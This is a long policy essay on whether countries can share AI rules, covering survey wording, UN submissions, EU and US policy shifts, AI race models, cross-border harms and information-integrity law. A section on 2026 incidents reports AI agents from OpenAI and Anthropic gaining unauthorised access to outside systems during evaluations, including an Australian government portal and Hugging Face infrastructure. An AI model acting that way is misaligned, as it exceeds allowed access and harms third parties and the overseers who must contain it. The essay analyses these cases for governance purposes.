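General support for AI regulation reveals little about which rules people want. A survey led by Melbourne Business School with the accounting firm KPMG covered over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, and 70% believed that regulation was needed, according to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*. That 70% would include people who want labels on fake videos as well as people who want a licence for every frontier model.

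### Wording, translation and response styles

Brazil looks like one of the countries most worried about AI in Pew's 2025 survey. But it was among the most positive, along with Nigeria, Vietnam and India, in a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the British firm Public First (GZERO Media, 2026). Brazilians may have changed their minds in a year, but differences in the questions probably explain more of the gap. The polling company Ipsos asks whether products and services that use AI make people nervous, and Brazil and Italy are both below its average. Ipsos also interviews people online, which in Brazil tends to reach a more urban and educated group than Pew's interviews at home.

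A country's rank in surveys of attitudes to AI can depend on the wording of the question. In YouGov's *AI's rise sparks more caution than optimism across 17 markets*, Indonesia has the highest share of people who feel "cautious", at 34%. Yet Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on several large surveys, describes Southeast Asian countries as consistently the most optimistic. Both findings can be true, because people can be cautious and optimistic at the same time.

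Translation makes it harder to compare survey answers across countries. The obvious French equivalent of "concerned" is *concerné*, which usually means "affected", while *inquiet* means something closer to "worried". A French survey that used *concerné* would measure something different from an English one that used "concerned". The World Risk Poll's 2025 questionnaire was translated into more than 130 languages, and independent reviewers checked the results, according to the Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026). Review catches errors like *concerné*, but it can't guarantee that a correct translation is as strong as the original word.

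People even disagree about what "AI" refers to. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, describe interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Most thought of chatbots and left out tools such as search, and some South Africans called all AI "ChatGPT". An abstract definition confused people, so Gallup instead described AI by its common uses and named tools, choosing examples for each country. This makes the question easier to understand, but people in different countries may have different products in mind when they answer.

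The interviewers also tried asking whether AI made people more hopeful or more worried. One Indian participant said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". A pollster who forced her to choose would have counted her as hopeful, along with people who had no worries. Gallup replaced the choice with a yes/no question about each feeling.

Response styles, or habits in answering surveys, can also look like opinions. In 1995 the psychologist Chuansheng Chen and colleagues found that students in Japan and Taiwan chose the midpoint of rating scales somewhat more often than students in the United States and Canada. In Pew's survey, 61% of South Koreans and 55% of Japanese chose "equally both", compared with 38% of Americans. As a rough check, among only those who picked a side, 83% of Americans (50 of 60 percentage points), 64% of Japanese (28 of 44) and 42% of South Koreans (16 of 38) were mainly concerned.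 The order stays the same, so a habit of choosing the middle doesn't explain the whole difference.

India's low figure needs a different correction, because about a quarter of Indians gave no answer. Among those who answered, 26% were mainly concerned, which is still about half the American share. China's results in the World Risk Poll are harder to correct, because Gallup used random samples almost everywhere else but drew its Chinese respondents from opt-in web panels. Pew found in other countries that people who are online almost constantly tend to be more excited about AI, so the Chinese panels probably overstate public enthusiasm.

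### What governments asked the UN for

According to Brookings, the UN's consultations drew over 1,500 written submissions in the six months before July's Global Dialogue in Geneva. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups ranked safety first, and transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

This looks more like a difference of interests than of values. The published summary shows a split between governments and most other participants. If national values had decided the rankings, a Kenyan ministry should have agreed more with a Kenyan campaign group than with a Swedish ministry. Governments have to fund data centres and training, and most of them represent countries with little computing power of their own. Unlike campaign groups, they also have to answer to voters if their country has no AI industry.

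The split could also reflect a disagreement between rich and poor countries, if most of the non-government submissions came from rich ones. Breaking the rankings down by country would show which explanation is right. Rankings don't show how strongly people feel, however. A government that scores capacity-building at 10 and safety at 9 ranks them in the same order as one that scores them at 10 and 2, but the first would be much easier to bring into a safety agreement.

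Negotiators can bargain with countries that want capacity-building by offering to pay for it. Zambia's abstention over funding in November's committee vote is a small example.

### Two governments that changed course

In the summer of 2026, the EU acted less cautiously than its reputation would suggest, and the United States less boldly.

The EU's 16-month delay applies to the AI Act's heaviest duties, which cover high-risk systems such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, until EU lawmakers postponed them in a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. The Act's transparency rules still took effect on 2 August, Brookings notes. Supporters of the delay argued that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready and that European firms had to stay competitive. These are arguments about practicality and economic interest,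 and neither implies that a biased hiring system is less serious than it was in 2024, when the Act became law. The duties were also postponed rather than repealed, so the EU's eventual threshold may be the same.

Ten days after President Trump signed his order disclaiming mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. In October the legal publication Lawfare described the administration's approach as a de facto licensing system. Public opinion can't explain such a quick change, since the share of Americans mainly concerned about AI rose by only two points between June 2025 and June 2026.

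US officials' appetite for risk may never have changed, and they may have thought that two models exceeded their existing threshold. Strategic interest may also have played a part, because governments mainly use export controls to keep technology from foreign rivals. On any of these readings, the administration's stated opposition to licensing was a poor guide to how it would treat a particular model.

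### Is Europe more cautious than America?

People were contrasting European caution with American boldness long before AI, but most who wrote about it argued from a few famous cases. The economist James Hammitt, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener and colleagues tested the idea in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (2005). They listed almost 3,000 risks to health, safety and the environment, picked 100 at random, and judged which side had regulated each one more strictly each year from 1970 to 2004.

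Across the 100 risks in the study, European and American rules did not differ significantly in strictness on average. European rules became modestly stricter relative to American ones after about 1990, but the most common pattern for an individual risk was no change in relative strictness. Wiener and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a later book of case studies, *The Reality of Precaution* (2011). Europe was stricter about hormones in beef, for example, while the United States was stricter about blood donors who might have been exposed to mad cow disease.

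The political scientist David Vogel found a clearer pattern in *The Politics of Precaution* (2012). He argued that the United States generally had stricter rules than Europe from the 1960s until about 1990, and that Europe then overtook it. He attributed the reversal to changes in public pressure, in the views of the people in power, and in how much scientific evidence officials needed before they could act.

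The choice of cases probably explains much of the disagreement. If Europe overtook the United States on 10 risks out of 100, and those 10 got the most news coverage, a researcher who studied only those 10 would see a dramatic reversal, while one who averaged all 100 would see a small shift. Vogel deliberately studied risks that had become politically important, which now include AI, so his account is probably the better guide to what may happen next. The three causes he identifies can all change within a decade or two.

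Both studies are evidence against a fixed national temperament, and they suggest comparing countries on one risk at a time. The EU is stricter than the US federal government about AI in hiring, but it may not be stricter about models that can break into computer systems.

### Shared goals in 1,041 documents

Turobov reports that major international bodies have similar priorities for AI, including accountability for algorithms, help for workers, data protection, and uses in health and climate policy. His team at the Bennett School, which had expected to find fragmentation, analysed 1,041 policy documents produced over a decade by bodies including the UN, NATO, the OECD and the World Trade Organization. This set is much larger than the one in the team's earlier study of four regional and economic groups. Because governments form these bodies, the finding suggests that national values do not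 differ deeply on every subject.

As in the earlier study, the bodies differed more over methods. On transparency, APEC emphasises that human officials should keep the final say, while ASEAN wants people to know when an AI system affects a decision about them. The African Union wants explanations that make sense in local terms, and the G20 relies on agreed principles. Turobov argues that all four approaches let people examine, contest and correct AI decisions. That seems generous to some of them, because a woman who learns that an algorithm rejected her loan can't correct the decision unless someone is required to hear her appeal.

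Turobov also argues that the agreement will last because the bodies reached it independently, in response to shared problems. But many governments belong to several of these bodies, and he notes that the G20 endorsed the OECD's AI principles. The 1,041 documents are therefore not all independent evidence of agreement.

A bigger problem is that such bodies usually need every member's consent to a text, so diplomats remove whatever the members can't agree on. If 20 governments each had ten priorities and all shared only three of them, their joint statement would list those three, and a researcher reading it would see complete agreement. Turobov's analysis is good evidence that some common goals exist, but it can't show how much governments disagree about everything else.

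### Which differences look deep

Differences between countries in general caution don't seem deeply rooted. Public worry varies as much within countries as between them, governments change course within months, and Europe and America have each been stricter than the other on some risks. Negotiators who treat a country's current position as part of its culture may give it a permanent exemption that its next government wouldn't have asked for.

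The demand for access will probably last longer, because building data centres and training engineers takes years. But it is mostly a difference in interests, and other countries can do something about it.

Distrust of foreign regulators is a more serious obstacle. Only 7% of Japanese trust China to regulate AI effectively, compared with 79% of Nigerians. That gap is much wider than any the survey found in concern about AI. Only 23% of Turks trust the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 70% of Israelis. People's trust in a country on AI follows their general view of that country. Among Turks, 57% of those who like the United States trust it on AI, compared with only 12% of those who dislike it. More evidence about AI would probably do little to change this trust, though a different American government might.

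However, people don't always trust their own government most. Across the 25 countries, a median of 53% trust the EU to regulate AI, almost the same as the 55% who trust their own country. In Greece, 38% trust the EU and only 22% trust their own country, while Americans trust the two about equally, at 43% for the EU and 44% for the United States. So the public might accept a common body that neither the United States nor China controlled more readily than talk of sovereignty suggests.

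Countries probably differ most deeply over who may judge speech. American courts have protected much false political speech since the 1960s, and China has blocked foreign websites since the 1990s. Both practices have continued through many changes of leader. Pew's poll questions about concern and trust don't cover this, so the evidence comes from law and history.

Better surveys could separate people's estimates of risk from their appetite for it by giving everyone the same facts. Pollsters could tell people in each country that a medical AI system would prevent 30 deaths a year and cause 10, ask whether their government should allow it, and vary the numbers. If Indians and Americans gave similar answers, their present disagreement would probably be about how dangerous AI is. If Americans still refused more often, the two publics would differ in their appetite for risk or in the weight they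 give to deaths caused by a machine. Repeating the question with a different harm, such as a disrupted election, would help distinguish between those two explanations.

Governments would need a different test, because they can misstate their reasons. Donors could offer to fund computing power for countries that accept a testing requirement. If a government that had objected to the requirement took the offer, that would show its objection was at least partly about interests. A government that refused a generous offer might object on principle or doubt that the money would arrive. Regulators could also publish the risk estimate and the risk limit behind each decision, as some already do for chemicals and dams.

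Gallup is collecting answers about AI in more than 140 countries for its 2026 World Poll, which will make it much easier to compare how people use AI and feel about it. But the answers won't show how much risk people would accept, because someone can be worried about a system and still want it allowed. The World Risk Poll runs every two years and has included questions about AI before, so its next wave, due in 2027, could include the question about the medical system.

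## When does one country's risk become another's?

If Indians would accept a medical AI system that Americans would refuse, the two countries do not need to agree, because the system's mistakes would kill patients only in the country that allowed it. Letting each country decide is easy to defend in this case, but much harder when the harm could spread across borders, as a pandemic would. Supporters of national control tend to argue from the first kind of harm and supporters of binding rules from the second, so both can be right about their own examples.

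### How one careless country raises the total

Suppose that country i has a yearly chance pᵢ of causing a harm that reaches everyone. If the chances are independent, an accident in one country makes an accident in another neither more nor less likely. Each country gets through the year safely with probability 1 − pᵢ, and multiplying these probabilities together (the symbol ∏ below) gives the chance that they all do. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore

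P = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

Here is the formula at work for five countries.

| | Risk in each of four careful countries | Risk in the fifth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five are careful | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| The fifth is careless | 0.1% | 2% | 2.4% |
| The careful four halve their risk | 0.05% | 2% | 2.2% |
| The fifth halves its risk | 0.1% | 1% | 1.4% |

Over ten years, the careless country raises the chance of a disaster from about 5% to about 22%.

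Halving the fifth country's risk achieves more because its risk is larger. A cut of a given size, say 0.05 percentage points, lowers the total by almost the same amount whichever country makes it. The fifth country could match the effect of the careful four halving their risks just by cutting its own from 2% to 1.8%. That would probably be far easier, because a careless country hasn't yet taken the easy precautions.

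Real risks are often correlated. If all five countries relied on the same flawed safety test, they might all miss the same danger in the same year. In the extreme case, if each country had a 0.1% annual risk of an accident, the chance of any accident in a given year would be 0.1% instead of 0.5%, but all five accidents would happen at once. The extra accidents make little difference if one is enough to start a pandemic, but they matter a lot for cyberattacks, because countries under attack can't lend each other engineers.

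The careless country accounts for most of the total risk even if accidents in different countries are correlated. The total always lies between the largest single risk and the sum of them all, which here means between 2% and 2.4%. If it is 2%, the careful countries have accidents only in years when the careless one does too, so halving their risk would not reduce the total.

### Weakest links

In the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett sorts public goods by how national efforts combine to produce them. Public goods benefit countries whether or not they helped pay for them. For a weakest-link good, the result depends on the country that does least. Eradicating a disease is the clearest example, since one country that still has it can reinfect the others. Preventing drug resistance is another, because a resistant strain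 that develops where doctors prescribe badly will spread to other countries.

In the five-country example, safety from AI disasters is only approximately a weakest-link good. The four careful countries gain a little by halving their risk, whereas they would gain nothing if safety were strictly a weakest-link good. If the fifth country's risk fell to 0.1%, all five would matter equally. The weakest-link comparison is therefore most useful while one country is much more dangerous than the rest.

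Smallpox eradication also suggests that the weakest link may need help more than punishment. By the 1960s rich countries had eliminated smallpox at home, but some poor countries lacked the means to do so. About $98 million in international aid helped to complete eradication, which was worth roughly $1.35 billion a year to the world. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007) points out that the money was still hard to raise. An AI equivalent might pay for engineers and testing laboratories in countries that have powerful models but can't evaluate them. It would do nothing about a rich country that could test its models but chose not to. AI precautions also have to continue every year, whereas everyone could stop vaccinating once smallpox was eradicated.

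Barrett doubts that treaties suit weakest-link goods, which may need every country to take part. The World Health Organization partly avoids this problem by making its regulations binding on every member that doesn't explicitly reject them. An AI body could adopt the same rule. A government could still refuse a limit on AI help with biological weapons, but it would have to do so publicly.

A country can also put others at risk by mistake. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome even if everyone is trying to act responsibly. Suppose five governments each consider approving the release of a model that is too dangerous, and each independently has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If release needed the approval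 of three of the five, the chance would fall to about 6%. However, a majority rule would sometimes block a safe model that one government had rightly approved.

### Counting only what happens at home

Governments may accept too much risk even when their estimates are correct. Suppose a disaster would cost the world $1 trillion, and the careless fifth country would bear 2% of that, or $20 billion. For $300 million a year, it could halve its annual risk from 2% to 1%. The precaution would save the country an average of only $200 million a year, so a government that counts only losses at home will turn it down, even though it would save the world an average of $10 billion a year.

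A country that would bear a quarter of the loss would save $2.5 billion, so it would gladly pay. It therefore helps that most frontier developers are in the United States and China, which are large enough to suffer a good part of any worldwide disaster. But each would still ignore most of the damage, because it would fall on other countries.

A country that prevents a bioterrorist attack gets only a fraction of the benefit, and it can't rely on other countries to prevent one. In a chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Barrett therefore expects governments to spend too little on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for instance by stockpiling vaccines. The help Executive Order 14409 gives hospitals and banks fits this pattern, although good cyber defence also has some benefits abroad.

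Counting only its own citizens can also make a government too strict. An AI model for designing vaccines might save 1,000 lives a year worldwide, including 20 in the country that developed it, while its errors killed 30 people there. Such a government would ban the model, and 980 people a year would die in other countries without it.

Vaccines are what Barrett calls a best-shot good, because one country's success is enough for everyone. An American charity, the March of Dimes, funded the research behind both main polio vaccines, and the whole world uses them. The formula for disasters also works for discoveries. If the leading country has a 50% chance of finding a vaccine and four others have 5% each, the chance that somebody finds it is 59%. A ban in the leading country cuts this to 19%. If all five had a 50% chance, a ban in one would cut it only from 97% to 94%.

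A strict national law therefore harms foreigners most when the leading country passes it. A worldwide ban would harm them even more, because nobody else could do the work.

### When countries race

The five-country example treats each country's risk as fixed, but a government may take more risk because a rival is close behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a contest between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

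A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows any capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster whenever it wins, which happens one time in n if there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance when

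s = μ/(en)

When two teams are bitter enemies (e = 1) and μ = 1.5, each chooses a safety level of 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25%. With five such teams, the safety level falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%.

More information makes the race more dangerous. The model's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams when μ = 1.5.

| What each team knows | Bitter enemies (e = 1) | Milder rivals (e = 0.5) |
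|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 50% | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 52% | 30% |

A team that knows it is weak tries to compensate by skimping on safety. When both teams' capabilities are public, the leader can take precautions without losing its lead if the rival is far behind, but not if the rival is close. Openness about capabilities is slightly worse than secrecy between bitter enemies and slightly better between milder rivals.

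Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their model, a larger lead only makes winning more likely, and a number called decisiveness sets how much more likely. A lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning at a decisiveness of 6, but barely more than 50% at 1. When luck matters a lot, a small lead isn't worth cutting corners on safety for, so public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races (above about 6 in the case they plotted).

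The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the United States, believing it was behind, built its own faster. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. President Trump's claim that America leads China in AI "by a lot" could reduce the danger or increase it. If the lead is real and China can see it, both models imply that the United States can be more cautious. If China can't check the claim, it may skimp on safety to close a gap that doesn't exist.

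In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose the unsafe option more often when they fell behind or when their opponent had just chosen it, and less often when they were ahead. Their attitudes to risk mattered less. These results come from exploratory analysis, and participants in an experiment aren't governments, but the results are another reason not to treat a government's risky behaviour as a fixed national trait.

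Racing also looks less attractive to a government that counts the damage it would do to its own country. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common view that racing is each country's best choice whatever its rival does. The earlier table of company profits can show how that view might fail, if X and Y are now countries and each one that skips testing adds 2.5 units of expected damage to both. X then does better by testing if Y tests (10 against 9.5) and by skipping if Y skips (3 against 2.5). Each country would therefore keep a promise to test as long as it trusted the other to do the same. If each country that skipped added more than 3 units of damage to both, each would test whatever the other did.

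The models mostly assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, but companies that come second release AI systems too. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the outcome, both sides invested less in safety, because each bore the full cost of its own precautions but shared the benefit with its rival.

### Which harms cross borders

Whether one country's risk becomes another's depends on how far the harm spreads and whether the government of the people harmed could have protected them with its own laws.

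| Harm | Whose decision creates the risk | What the victims' government can do |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives bad medical advice | Usually the government where people use it | Regulate or ban the chatbot |
| Someone misuses a model with open weights | The developer's government | Punish misuse at home and strengthen defences |
| An AI agent enters a foreign computer system | The developer's government | Strengthen defences and demand an explanation |

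A chatbot that tells a diabetic in Nairobi to skip her insulin may come from California, but Kenya can require warnings, make the company pay or block the product. Other countries might learn from Kenya's choice, but they have little ground for overruling it. The case for leaving the decision to Kenya is weaker if it can't afford a regulator, though that is more a reason to help Kenya regulate than to impose a global rule. Fraud and influence campaigns fall between domestic and cross-border risks, because the people behind them are often abroad.

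When one government allows a developer to publish a model's weights, it in effect allows people everywhere to use them. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability that gives it a 0.1% chance each year of contributing to a disaster. If the developer runs the model on its own servers and withdraws it after a year, the total risk is 0.1%. If it publishes the weights and people use them for ten years, the total is about 1%, assuming the yearly risk stays the same. That yearly risk might fall as defences improve, or rise as people learn to get more out of the model.

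The benefits of open weights also cross borders and last. Stauffacher points out that any country can adapt the open models that China and Switzerland have released. A model that helps translate between Yoruba and English would have almost entirely beneficial effects abroad. Openness alone is therefore a poor test of whether a release needs a common limit. Regulators would have to look at what the model can do and how much it adds to the models people already have.

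Harm can also spread through shared infrastructure. Stauffacher describes how strikes on Gulf data centres in June 2026 disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the fighting. Stricter AI laws in those countries would not have prevented the disruption.

### The incidents of 2026

The clearest cross-border case so far is the breach of 18 June 2026, when the OpenAI agent got into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, an Australian government agency. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026), which gives the date, reports that the agent was researching public spending on medicines. ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026) reports that the agent reached public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI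 said the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

The known damage was small, but OpenAI did not tell Australian officials about the breach until 10 September, 12 weeks after it happened. The company had discovered it in August and said it had been checking the facts and what information the agent had accessed. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI took "way too long".

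The agent was taking part in an internal OpenAI evaluation when it entered the portal. The mandatory pre-release testing proposed in the Finnish-Norwegian call would not by itself have prevented the breach, because the breach happened during a test. An Australian ban on selling the model wouldn't have helped either, because OpenAI wasn't selling it. Rules for this kind of risk would have to cover how companies contain their models during development.

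Other incidents affected organisations in several sectors:

- OpenAI's models reached the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls this the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found from its models.
- Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems in four incidents, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes. All four happened during cybersecurity evaluations.
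- Claude also took unintended actions on websites that included some belonging to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the real-world impact was minimal.
- OpenAI's agents accessed public information on two websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, along with Census Bureau data, as Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, report. The research lab Transluce found unexpected activity on other federal and state sites, and couldn't clearly attribute some of it to OpenAI.

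By late September OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). These cases show that agents can enter systems their developers never meant them to touch, but they are weaker evidence of harm between countries. The American agencies dealt with American companies, and Anthropic chose not to name the organisations in its October report. Australia's is the only foreign government in these cases to have publicly described a breach of its own system.

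### What incident data would settle

To measure spillovers, investigators would need to know which government had authority over the developer, where the victims were and how much harm they suffered. Counting incidents alone could hide how much harm crosses borders. If a year had 200 domestic incidents costing $1 million each and one incident costing $500 million, 90% of it abroad, 64% of the total harm would fall abroad even though only one incident in 201 crossed a border.

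They would also need to know how much activity the incidents came from. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. After finding a fourth elsewhere, it searched roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious, or one in 120 million. Both rates are correct, but they describe different activities. A regulator who compared Anthropic's second rate with another company's rate for cybersecurity evaluations could wrongly conclude that Anthropic was thousands of times safer.

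Companies that search harder will find more incidents, so a company with a clean record may not have looked. Comparing companies' records fairly would require every developer to search the same kinds of activity and let outsiders check a sample. Bengio and colleagues report that systematic data on the frequency and severity of fraud, blackmail and similar uses of AI-generated content remain limited.

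A common reporting form should allow for unforeseen incidents. When the lung disease SARS broke out in China, international health rules required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever, so China had no legal duty to report it. A list of AI incidents drawn up before 2026 might likewise have covered stolen model weights but missed an agent that broke into a statistics portal while looking up an answer. A catch-all clause could cover effects abroad that nobody thought to list.

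No set of incident reports will directly measure the chance of a catastrophe. After N country-years without one, statisticians can be about 95% confident that the yearly chance per country is below 3/N, assuming that the chance stays constant and the years are independent. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take 3,000 country-years without a catastrophe, or 600 years for five countries.

Near misses could give an earlier estimate. If AI agents broke into 20 foreign systems a year and one break-in in 10,000 led to a catastrophe, the yearly chance of a catastrophe would be about 0.2%. Good reporting would establish the number of break-ins. Investigators could narrow down the share that would lead to catastrophe by working out what each agent could have damaged and which safeguards would have stopped it, though governments would probably still disagree about the answer.

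## Can information integrity share a framework with safety?

Governments may disagree about how close an AI agent's break-in came to causing a catastrophe, but they would recognise a catastrophe if one happened. Almost every government also agrees that a bioweapon is harmful, and a laboratory can measure whether a model helps people make one. Governments have no such common ground on false information. No comparable test can settle whether a video claiming an election was stolen is false, and the government that wants to remove the video may be the one accused of stealing the election.

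Mistakes about speech are also harder to correct, because a censor who removes a true report of election fraud also removes the evidence of the mistake. By contrast, if a regulator wrongly blocks a model that designs vaccines, the developer can publish its test results and appeal.

Even an honest and fairly accurate moderator would remove a lot of true speech. Suppose 1% of a million political posts are false, and the moderator judges each post correctly 95% of the time. The moderator removes 9,500 of the 10,000 false posts, but also 49,500 of the 990,000 true ones, so 84% of the removed posts are true. A government that cares most about public order might accept that, while one that cares most about free speech would not.

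### What four jurisdictions require

The EU's newest rules mostly require disclosure rather than regulate whether content is true. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to put machine-readable marks on its output. Deployers, who use AI professionally, must disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a person has substantively reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility (Cooley, *EU AI Act*, 2026). The European Commission says the rules are meant to reduce deception and manipulation (*Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, 2026). Systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. A company that fails to add them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is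 higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

The EU's Digital Services Act covers what happens after publication. The largest platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to elections. Because platforms must act on harms that are hard to define, the Act gives officials more influence over speech than a labelling rule does, although it doesn't make false statements illegal.

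China's 2023 rules on generative AI hold providers responsible for keeping output within existing law and require security assessments before a public launch, according to Digital Watch's *Global AI governance and emerging regulatory approaches*. The rules also require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or harms the country's image. Since September 2025, separate measures have required visible labels on much AI-made content and hidden ones in the file's metadata. Their stated aims include protecting citizens' rights and the public interest, which an EU official could endorse. China and the EU differ in who interprets the public interest and whether anyone can challenge that interpretation in an independent court.

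India amended its internet rules in February 2026 to require labels on synthetic audio and video. Large platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and check the answer. They must also remove unlawful content within three hours of an official order. The government presents these rules as a way to keep the internet open and safe. Removing a forged video that quickly may prevent a riot, but the deadline leaves platforms little time to question an order.

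In 2023 the Indian government made a rule that let it set up a unit to identify false information about its own business. The Bombay High Court struck the rule down in September 2024.

In the United States, the First Amendment prevents the government from punishing most false speech. The Supreme Court held in 2012 that Congress couldn't make it a crime simply to lie about receiving a military medal, partly because other people could expose the lie. In 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes, challenged by the maker of an AI parody of Kamala Harris. US law does allow narrower rules, such as those against fraud, and the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones.

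American officials also object to other countries' platform rules. In late 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because it considered the platform's blue checkmarks deceptive. The EU accepted X's proposed remedies in July 2026 (Boursorama, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026), but X still wants a court to annul the fine. Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026) reports that in September the US Justice Department backed X and accused the Commission of "regulatory overreach". A Commission spokesperson replied that the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws that protect its citizens.

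A checkmark is a mark of origin. It once told users that staff had checked who was behind an account, but X later sold it to subscribers. The complaint about it therefore had nothing to do with anyone's opinions, yet US officials describe the law behind the fine as online censorship. Evidently, a rule can provoke a dispute about speech even if it doesn't address what is true. The US position is also in some tension with its defence of national choice at the Security Council, although it can answer that European rules reach American companies.

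### The UN principles and four test cases

The United Nations' Global Principles for Information Integrity are meant to limit all of these governments. They call on states to restrict expression only in exceptional cases, by law, and only as far as necessary for aims such as protecting other people's rights, public order or morals. They also call on states not to shut down the internet or run information operations that deliberately spread disinformation, and on companies to label AI content and publish governments' requests to remove posts.

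No jurisdiction here fully fits the principles. China's control of the press contradicts the demand for independent media, and Indian authorities regularly shut down the internet in parts of the country. The principles also refer to states' duty under human rights law to ban propaganda for war and incitement to hatred. The United States entered a reservation to that duty because of the First Amendment when it ratified the relevant treaty in 1992. China has signed the treaty but not ratified it. The term "public order" is also broad enough to give whoever applies it a great deal of discretion.

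The table shows roughly how the law in each jurisdiction treats four acts. The details would depend on who published the content and why.

| Act | EU | China | India | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled fake video of a politician | Breaks the AI Act if made professionally, with lighter duties for satire | Breaks labelling rules, and may also be banned content | Breaks labelling rules | Often lawful; some states restrict it near elections |
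| Sexualised image of a real person without consent | AI systems for making it banned since December 2026 | Illegal | Illegal, with rapid removal | A federal crime to publish; platforms must remove it after a valid request |
| False voting instructions | Mainly national law; Germany punishes tricking people out of voting | Banned as false information, though few offices have direct elections | Can be an election offence | States may ban deliberate deception about how to vote |
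| AI-written criticism of the government | Lawful; may need a label if nobody reviewed it | Banned if officials consider it subversive | Generally lawful, but officials can order removal on grounds such as public order | Protected |

Countries are closest to agreement on the sexualised image, where the victim can say whether she consented. False voting instructions come next, because anyone can check the date of an election or the address of a polling station. American law is generally more permissive about political speech, but the Supreme Court said in 2018 that states may ban messages intended to mislead voters about voting procedures. A common rule on such messages looks possible if it covers only dates, places and methods of voting. If it also covered claims about whether the count was honest, it would again raise the question of who judges whether a claim is true.

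The four jurisdictions disagree so much about criticism of the government that any common wording would be either empty or unacceptable to at least one of them.

### How countries responded to Grok

In late December 2025, users of X found that its chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs on request to undress people, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that number from a sample, so the true total could be lower or higher.

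Asian governments moved fastest. India sent X a formal notice about obscene images on 2 January and gave it 72 hours to report its actions, according to The Jakarta Post's *Elon Musk's Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualized AI deepfakes* (2026). *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026) reports that Indonesia and Malaysia then became the first countries to block Grok. The Philippines followed, and all three restored access within weeks, after promises of better safeguards.

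European authorities left Grok available while they investigated. The British regulator Ofcom opened an inquiry on 12 January, and Keir Starmer, then prime minister, warned, "if X cannot control Grok, we will" (Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*). The EU ordered X to preserve its documents on Grok, and French prosecutors widened a criminal investigation, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Global backlash over Grok-generated explicit deepfakes*. The European Commission opened a formal investigation later that month and had not finished it by early December.

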